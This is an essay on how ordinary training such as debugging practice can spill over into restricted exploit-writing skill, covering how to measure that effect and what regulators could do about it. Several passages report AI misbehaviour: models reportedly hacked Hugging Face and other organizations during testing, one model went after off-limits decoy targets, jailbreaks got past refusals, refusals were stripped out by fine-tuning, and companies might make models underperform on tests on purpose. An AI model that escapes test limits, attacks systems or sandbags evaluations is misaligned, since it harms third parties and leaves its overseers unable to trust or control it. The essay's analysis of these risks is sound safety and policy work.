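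Chance can produce large differences too. In the earlier example, the control solved 24% of exploit exercises and the trained copy solved 38%. If the test has 100 exercises, the 95% interval for that 14-point difference runs from about 1 to 27 points. With 400 exercises, it runs from about 8 to 20. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point would change the scores further, so the tester should train each version several times.

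To assess a frontier model, testers would usually have to experiment on small models and extrapolate. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 collections of training text. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections would be better for a model with 1 billion parameters only about 80% of the time, even though the larger model was less than seven times the size.

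Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in the learning rate could reverse which of two data collections looked better. With very small learning rates, a 125-million-parameter model's rankings of 23 collections correlated above 0.95 with those from a carefully tuned model eight times as large. This method preserves the order, but a regulator also needs to know the size of the effect.

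The size of spillover in a large model is hard to predict from smaller ones. Suppose spillover is 2 points at 1 billion parameters, 4 points at 10 billion and 6 points at 100 billion. A straight line through these results predicts 8 points at a trillion. If each measurement has a margin of error of 3 points, the prediction's margin is about 4.6 points, assuming the line continues. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how task scores change with scale and found a close fit to a straight-line trend in only 39% of cases.

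Better tuning makes trends measured in small models more accurate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found accurate trends in the training error of very small models, but only after trying 256 combinations of settings. They still warn that extrapolation compounds small errors, and they expect experiments that compare training data, as a spillover test does, to need different techniques.

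Small models may score zero on an exploit test however they were trained. A tester can then measure the probability each copy assigns to a correct solution, which may rise before the model can produce one. Using such measures, *DataDecide* predicted the better collection of training data more than 80% of the time for several benchmarks, including two on programming, with 0.01% of the computation.

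### Testing checkpoints during one training run

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A tester can give each checkpoint the same exploit test and compare the dates of any jumps in the score with the developer's log of changes to the training mixture. This costs much less than training new models, but the tester needs the checkpoints, the log and the settings for the run.

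Suppose the exploit score rises by 1 point a week until the developer adds debugging exercises, then by 4 points a week for the next three weeks. The extra rise is 3 points a week for three weeks, or 9 points in total. But the developer may have changed the learning rate or added other data in the same week. To separate these effects, the developer can rerun the three weeks from the last checkpoint before the change, leaving out only the debugging exercises.

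Such restarts work best when they are short. Lee and colleagues calculated how much each block of training data affected their model, then removed blocks and retrained to check. In four windows of 100 steps, the predicted and actual effects had median correlations of at least 0.86. Over a smaller model's full run of about 30,000 steps, the correlation was only about 0.2. Rankings of individual blocks did not hold in runs with different random starting points, but some patterns for whole categories of data did. A regulator should ask about the effect of debugging exercises as a category rather than about particular documents.

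Testers also need enough checkpoints. *PRISM* (2026) reports scores for a 3-billion-parameter model after different amounts of extra training on mathematics and code. Its mathematics average rose from 26.3 to 40.2 after about 10 billion tokens, then levelled off near 42. Its code average rose from 1.3 to 9.6 but fell to 7.6 by 31 billion tokens, so a tester with only the first and last checkpoints would have underestimated the best code score. On a set of advanced science questions, the model scored between 19% and 23% with no consistent trend. Guessing would score 25%, so those questions could not have revealed much spillover.

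The correlation between two test scores can differ from model to model. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned several open models with up to 32 billion parameters to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the checkpoints on seven other sets of sentence pairs. After they controlled for progress on the training task, scores on the same two tests could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another. All the tests involved one type of task, so correlations between skills as different as debugging and exploit development could vary even more. A regulator should therefore test checkpoints from the model it wants to assess.

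### The cost of reaching the threshold

A tester can also measure how near a model is to a capability threshold by the cost of the further training it needs. The distance to a threshold T is

the lowest cost c at which R(model, then further training that costs c) ≥ T

R is again the score on the restricted test. If the threshold is 35% on the exploit test, the matched control might need $400,000 of further training to reach it, while the copy trained on debugging might need $50,000. Training on debugging would then have cut the cost of adding the restricted skill to one-eighth, even if both copies started with the same score.

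The tester first specifies who might do the further training and what data, tools and money they would have. The tester then fine-tunes the model at several budgets and records the budget at which it crosses the threshold. This requires access to the model's parameters or the developer's help, and a secure place to train a model that could become dangerous. The usual error is to overestimate the budget required, because an outsider may have a better method or better data than the tester. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses a related measure, the amount of later training data a model needs to reach a given prediction error, and reports that a small amount of early training on abstract procedures greatly reduces it.

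Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI tested how close further training could bring it to the company's own capability thresholds. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a technically skilled adversary with a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further on biology with a web browser and, separately, on 264 capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercises. Even after this training, gpt-oss was weaker overall than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's "High" threshold in both areas. OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" even after strong fine-tuning, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

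Practice on 264 hacking exercises hardly improved gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. Much of what the model still needed to reach the hacking threshold therefore consisted of permitted skills. A developer who improved those skills for ordinary programming could bring such a model closer to the threshold than the exercises did. The experiment didn't test this. Its training set also included no real-world zero-days, so better hacking data might have had more effect.

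Reaching a score threshold is also different from being able to cause harm. CSIS recommends measuring how far a given actor is from causing a given harm, because a state laboratory already has materials and staff that a novice lacks.

### Comparing internal features

Testers with access to a model's parameters can run it on debugging and exploit exercises and record which features are active in both. They can then suppress the shared features and see whether both skills get worse. Overlap alone is a poor measure of spillover, because earlier experiments showed that training on one task can damage another that uses the same components.

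Zhao and colleagues used a simpler comparison. Each layer of their models contained many small networks, called experts, and a router that sent each token to a few of them. Changing the training mixture changed which experts were active. This fits their finding that some kinds of data compete and others help one another. But two tasks may use the same expert for different purposes, so shared routing does not establish spillover.

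The dot product of two gradients, described earlier, is another tempting shortcut. Lee and colleagues tried a version based on a single checkpoint, and its predictions had almost no correlation with the results of retraining. Wang and colleagues explain how such predictions can go wrong. For larger training steps, the change in exploit error after a debugging step also depends on H, which describes how the slopes of the exploit error change as the parameters move:

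−η · (g_D · g_E) + (η²/2) · (g_D · H g_D)

In the three-parameter example, g_D · g_E was 9. Suppose the second product, g_D · H g_D, is 600. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the exploit error changes by −0.09 + 0.03 = −0.06. With 0.04, it changes by −0.36 + 0.48 = +0.12. The same debugging exercise therefore reduces exploit error at the lower learning rate and increases it at the higher one.

These methods are too immature for a regulator to clear or restrict a skill based on their results alone, but they may help the regulator decide which training experiments to run.

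### Why a low score proves little

Poor elicitation can make a model with a restricted skill look harmless. The released version of gpt-oss scored 0 on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained it further in biology, it scored above the expert baseline. Testers should therefore report how much effort went into elicitation along with the score. CSIS also recommends retesting after material changes in a model's performance.

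A model or its developer might also lower a score on purpose. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers the possibility that companies make their models underperform on tests of AI research to avoid stricter limits. It suggests fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks and having AI auditors check the company's work for signs that it trained them to underperform. It also recommends that auditors see test results for models that a company uses only internally.

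Fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as reveal one. A score that jumps after a few dozen examples may indicate a hidden skill, but permitted training can also prepare a model to learn quickly, as training on code did for arithmetic. The difference is important for catching a dishonest developer but matters much less for judging what an outsider could do, because the outsider can obtain the restricted skill with little fine-tuning either way.

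Tests that are too easy or too hard hide differences between models. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), Mistral Medium 3 answered every question in one mathematics set correctly. The partial correlation between its ability to answer questions and its ability to judge other models' answers was 0, because it had made no mistakes to compare. On OpenAI's simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. A spillover test based on either set of results would have found no spillover. Testers need exercises with a wide range of difficulty and, for long attacks, partial credit for completed steps.

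No number of failed attempts proves that a model lacks a skill. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at an exploit, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, because a model with that rate would fail all 300 about 5% of the time. A 1% success rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The calculation also applies only to the exercises, instructions and tools that the testers tried, and someone using different ones might succeed. Testers can therefore report only that they found no exploit skill with a stated amount of effort.

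### From a cheap screen to a costly experiment

Some developers already run cheap tests before expensive ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that starts with public biology and hacking benchmarks. Its "in-depth" stage includes attacks on secured practice targets and, more ambitiously, safe laboratory experiments with human participants. A regulator with the necessary legal powers could test for spillover in a similar order.

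| Stage | Access needed | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Screen across models | Test scores | Rank the candidates from task analysis |
| 2. Test existing checkpoints | Saved copies and the training log | Look for jumps after a change in permitted training |
| 3. Train small models with and without the candidate | An open model, suitable data and moderate computing power | Estimate spillover, before and after some in-domain training |
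| 4. Measure the cost of reaching the threshold | The model's parameters, or secure testing by the developer | Compare the cost with an outsider's likely budget |
| 5. Repeat part of the frontier model's training without the candidate | The developer's data, software and computing power | Measure spillover in the model itself |

A candidate that scores highly in task analysis should go on to the second stage even if the screen finds no effect, because a screen of 20 models can easily miss a real one. Feature comparisons could help choose the experiments in the third stage. If the fourth stage shows that an outsider could afford to take the model past the threshold, the regulator should require safeguards without waiting for the fifth. The fifth stage is worth running only if the regulator is considering limits on the permitted training itself.

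## What regulators can do about a spillover capability

Suppose tests show that training in debugging makes models much better at writing exploits. The regulator could respond with anything from requiring developers to report progress in debugging to limiting AI development as a whole. Broader measures leave fewer ways for models to gain the restricted skill, but they also prevent more useful work.

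### Reporting and testing

The mildest measure is to require reports on a permitted skill. A developer might have to report how much debugging practice it plans to give a model, how the model's checkpoints score on debugging and exploits, and how much more training would take the model past the exploit threshold. Reports take little effort and give the regulator time to order tests or prepare safeguards, but they don't prevent anything by themselves.

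EU law already obliges developers to report serious incidents, but they can only report what they know. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own AI agents are doing, and that the European Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Spillover is harder to notice than an incident because it appears only when somebody tests a skill that the training was not meant to improve.

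The regulator can make such tests automatically required by setting a threshold on the permitted skill. For example, any model that finds the cause of 80% of a standard set of crashes might have to take the exploit test before release. In the earlier example of a precursor test, one in ten new models could write exploits, and all of those passed the precursor test, along with 20% of the others. Out of 100 new models, 28 would take the expensive exploit test (the 10 that could write exploits and 18 of the other 90), and the remaining 72 could go straight to release.

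This has the weaknesses of any precursor test, and it may also discourage developers from looking for problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that companies have an incentive not to investigate dangerous properties if finding them brings a model under regulation. A regulator could reduce that incentive by choosing the tests itself and running them on every model from a large developer.

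### Filtering the training data

A regulator could also require developers to remove exploit code and attack techniques from the training data. The model would then get no direct training on attacks and would lack specialized facts about them, but it would be less useful to security engineers who want it to explain known attacks. It would still learn the debugging procedures, and the filtering experiments suggest that an outsider could restore the missing facts with few resources.

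A filtering rule can also fail when a company has more than one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer whose most powerful model is a sophisticated agent that lacks dangerous, non-public data on biological threats, while a much weaker model has such data. Using the two together could create serious risks that neither creates alone. Similarly, a strong debugger trained on filtered data could get exploit techniques from a small unfiltered model, so testers would have to test them together.

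### Limiting access at release

Another option is to leave the skill in the model and control who can use it, as OpenAI chose to do with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that access for defensive work would follow through Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue is one of two access levels for approved defenders that OpenAI had announced a month earlier in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

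Restricting access still allows much of the useful work. Ordinary programmers can use the model for debugging, and approved defenders can use its exploit skills to find flaws before attackers do. In November, OpenAI announced a separate model for such work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI offered it first to some customers in the program's offensive-testing level. The company credits it with finding at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox, and with work on 948 potential flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per potential flaw.

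The refusals that protect the general version do not block every prohibited request. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a company can close a suspicious account, but determined attackers can open new ones. The safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work.

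Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open models with the safeguards removed. This objection will grow stronger if ordinary coding practice also gives open models the restricted skill, since a company's access rules have no effect on open models. OpenAI also has a financial interest in deciding who counts as a defender. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. A regulator, rather than OpenAI, could set the criteria for who gets access.

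Rules on customer access also don't affect what a model does while its developer is testing it. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organizations during testing. To prevent such attacks, a developer needs isolated test computers, close monitoring and a model that keeps to its assigned task. OpenAI tested whether its models would keep to their task by setting up decoy targets they were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests without the usual safeguards, whereas Astra kept to its task.

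### Adding debugging to the list

The regulator could restrict the spillover capability itself. If a model had no practice at debugging, outsiders would have to do more fine-tuning to bring it to the exploit threshold. But the model would also be less useful to everyone who writes software, including the engineers who repair vulnerabilities.

Banning the training might not work, either. In the earlier invented experiment, the control solved 24% of the exploit exercises, and training on debugging and code review raised this to 38%. A ban on that training would keep the model below a threshold of 35% only if other training added less than 11 points. If four other kinds of permitted training each added 4 points, the model would still reach 40%. The regulator would then have to restrict some of those too, and each new restriction would bring the ban closer to a limit on general ability.

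A narrower entry would interfere less with useful training. The regulator could restrict exercises that reward a model for triggering memory errors but permit those that reward it only for fixing them. Or it could allow more than a set amount of debugging practice only at companies that protect their models' parameters from theft and give testers access to checkpoints.

### Ways of wording the rule

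If a hypothetical company trains a model only on debugging and the model becomes good at exploits, the wording of the law determines whether the company has broken it.

| Type of rule | Example | Position of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Developers may not train models on exploits | It complies |
| List with updates | The same, but the regulator may add skills | It complies until the regulator adds debugging |
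| Purpose | Developers may not train a model in order to improve its exploit skill | It complies unless it had that aim |
| Effect | Developers may not produce a model that scores above 35% on the exploit test | It breaks the law if the score passes 35%, even by accident |
| Foreseeable effect | Developers may not begin training that they could expect to take a model above 35% | It breaks the law if earlier tests gave it good reason to expect that result |

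A closed list is easy to follow and hard for officials to abuse, but it does nothing about spillover. As with the two versions of MacAskill's proposal, a purpose test misses unintended spillover, while an effect test may catch it only after the developer has paid for the training.

*Foreseeable effect* is a compromise. Ball and Ramakrishnan use similar language in a sample law, which covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of giving a model broad, human-like abilities. Their wording determines which companies the law covers, not what it forbids. If a regulator used the idea in a prohibition, its own spillover experiments would become evidence of what developers could foresee. Once it had published a finding that a certain amount of debugging practice adds 14 points, developers could hardly claim that such an effect was unforeseeable. They could still argue, often with some justification,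 that results from small models do not apply to theirs.

Effect tests can also be too broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss Texas' HB 1709, a 2025 bill on AI in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. It defined these decisions so broadly that a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would choose who saw the ad. A rule against any training that "could contribute" to hacking would similarly cover training an AI mathematics tutor.

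If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a detailed example of a list with updates. It restricts five kinds of research:

- better methods for creating frontier models
- training that is spread over many places or runs on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better manufacturing of AI chips
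- better chip designs

An international body classifies each activity as either Banned or Controlled, which means the body monitors the work. It can redraw the boundary or change the categories when conditions change or researchers ask.

A regulator could apply these two classes to spillover capabilities. Debugging research might start as Controlled, so that officials see the results, and only methods with a large measured effect on exploits would become Banned. But updates still come after the discovery, so a company could spend a year on work that the regulator then prohibits. The draft also prohibits teaching or publishing banned research, which might conflict with the US right to free speech. The page mentions a 1979 case over an article on the hydrogen bomb that might have settled a similar question, but the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

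### MIRI's case for a general limit

Some researchers would limit general AI development instead of particular skills. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. They mainly fear that superintelligence would escape human control and cause human extinction, and they consider even a 10% chance of this unacceptable. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities, so governments should apply cautious limits before training. If they are right about prediction, a regulator can't rely on finding every spillover capability in time.

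The proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and could use only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations at which SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have begun to regulate models.

Inspectors would also monitor every site with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden site could therefore exceed the lower limit, but not easily the upper one.

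A limit on computation alone would not stay effective, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve after four years what previously took 81 times as many. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about 7 on its own. The agreement therefore also restricts research on training methods, including some research that developers might describe as permitted work on mathematics or coding.

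Verification would include interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research. They would apply export controls on chips and chip-making equipment mainly to countries outside the agreement. They want governments to draw on their experience restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research and to keep the new restrictions as narrow as possible.

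The agreement would let people keep using existing AI, with exceptions for safe, narrow systems such as self-driving cars. But it would prevent the development of new general models, possibly for decades, including those that might have helped doctors or scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that a shorter pause depends on solving the problem of control quickly, perhaps with help from AI systems that are not yet trustworthy. They acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement.

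Their limits would do much less about restricted skills that models already have. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token, so the biothreat retraining that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood took about

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is about one eight-hundredth of the amount that would require approval. An outsider could therefore fine-tune an existing open model on exploits, or build better software around it, without breaking the training limits. Scher and colleagues recognize that once using a model can cause a catastrophe, governments also have to control its use, which requires more invasive inspections. They wrote before OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level.

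### Aguirre's limit on combined abilities

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes focusing the strictest rules on systems that combine autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (working across many subjects) and intelligence (doing the tasks well). He argues that this combination makes people so effective and would let AI replace them. He would encourage "Tool AI", which may be extremely capable but remains under human control because it does not have all three properties at a high level.

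A debugger that only suggests repairs to an engineer could be a tool in this sense. An agent that reads any program, tests its own ideas and works unsupervised for days might have all three properties. Aguirre's approach could therefore limit the long, unsupervised work that an attack requires while preserving much of the skill at reading code. But customers want coding agents to work unsupervised, so the economic cost would be considerable. A user could also add autonomy after release by connecting a tool to software that carries out its suggestions.

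Aguirre would support this distinction with hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, enforced partly by security features built into chips. Caps on running a model would also limit some gains made after training, such as those from repeated attempts at a task. More dangerous systems would need stronger safety guarantees before development and release.

He also proposes strict liability for systems with all three properties, so a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. More limited and controllable systems would be exempt. Strict liability suits spillover because it applies whether or not the developer meant to create the harmful skill. Courts would still have to trace an attack to a particular model, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

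### Slowing development instead of stopping it

General limits restrict useful improvements along with dangerous ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests four ways to slow AI development, some with larger drawbacks than others. It proposes starting with the simplest, then adopting either the second or the third, and eventually aiming for the fourth.

| Option | Example of the rule | Main weaknesses |
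|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They can prepare training data for later, and people can still make models cheaper to run |
| Shares of computing power | At least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Partners could generate training data for the company, and safety research can also improve capabilities |
| Age limit | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors have to recognize AI research |
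| Risk limit | Each company's activities carry less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month | Estimates are subjective, and companies or governments may put pressure on assessors |

The second option also causes spillover, because safety research can produce better general methods. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies publish the results and most of the code, so that no company gains an advantage by disguising ordinary research as safety work. It would begin with a safety share of about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies used all of it for capabilities. In one calculation, it assumes that a 25% safety share advances capabilities as much as using 5% of computing power on them directly. Added to the 5% left for open capability work, this doubles the computing power effectively devoted to capabilities to 10%.

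An age limit is useful against spillover because it works regardless of how a model acquired its research skill. It would burden customers less than MacAskill's training restrictions, since companies could release a new model to the public before their own researchers were allowed to use it. Auditors would still have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, but they would do so by looking at how people use a model. The AI Futures Project thinks this is possible with some practice.

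The fourth option would give companies a reason to choose safer methods as well as slower ones. The proposed limit is still very high. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would create a combined risk of

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

The AI Futures Project says that an unrestrained transition to superintelligence might carry a 75% risk, and that this could be lowered to about 40% without losing the lead to China. It gives these figures as examples and is highly uncertain about them.

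Competition with China is the usual objection to an American slowdown. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. Scher and colleagues expected this to take about six months. Under either estimate, the United States could slow down briefly without losing its lead, but not for the decades MIRI has in mind.

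These four options concern the speed of AI development and the danger of superintelligence. Fixed shares of computing power would provide most of their extra time while AI abilities are still fairly low, but the AI Futures Project thinks that time would be more useful later. None of the options would remove hacking skills from a model that people already use.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose choosing which developers to regulate based on the company rather than its models. Their sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI. This would exempt start-ups and let a regulator concentrate on the five to ten American companies they consider to be at the frontier. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

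They compare AI to finance, where products change quickly and their safety depends on everything else a company does. A change at a drug company usually doesn't make medicine that has already left the factory more dangerous, but a change at a bank can make its existing products more dangerous. Similarly, a company's existing model can become more dangerous when the company develops a new training method, improves the surrounding software, or combines the model with another one. A regulator with access to the whole company could see all of these changes.

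The amount of computation used in training is a poor substitute for such access. California's SB 1047 relied largely on this measure. In September 2024, the same month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1. The model improved greatly by learning to reason for longer before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. To apply a threshold, regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to produce synthetic training data.

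Company-based regulation determines who is subject to the rules, but a government still has to decide what the rules require. They could require spillover tests and limits on access, or only reports. A spending threshold also misses a small group that takes an open model and trains it on exploits. To cover such a group, a regulator needs rules about releasing model parameters or about exploit training itself.

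### What governments can demand now

The European Union has the clearest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three main powers that could each help with spillover.

| Power | What the AI Office can do | Possible use against spillover |
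|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand technical documents, summaries of training data and model reports | Look for exploit material in supposedly ordinary coding data |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, with independent experts and access to source code if necessary | Measure exploit skill after better elicitation |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Limit access to exploit skills or keep the model off the market |

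The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a company's promises legally binding, which may be the easiest way to obtain tests of saved checkpoints. These powers do not clearly let officials order a company to train a matched control. Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. Christoph cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and describes the current unit for the riskiest models as small.

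Developers must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce its risks. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers when those are not enough. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risks. The AI Office has also set up a channel for whistleblowers, who might know about undeclared exploit training.

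The hacking incidents during testing are an early trial of these powers. ECO reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

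It is disputed whether the AI Act covers such incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* cites legal experts who think the law applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Even on the official's reading, the AI Office might have to wait for a release or an escape before it could act on a restricted skill that appeared during training.

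In the United States, Ball and Ramakrishnan expected regulation to come mainly from the states. California passed a narrower law in 2025, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not restrict particular skills. Virkkunen said in November that several states were investigating the escapes. The AI Futures Project believes that the federal government could impose a slowdown with little preparation, but notes that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. An agency with the power to compel audits might also need it. OpenAI set the limits on Astra under its own framework.

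The UK's AISI has extensive testing experience, but it is not a regulator and relies on developers for access to unreleased models. If it found that training on ordinary coding had pushed a model past an exploit threshold, it could warn the developer and publish the result, but it has no power of its own to keep the model off the market.
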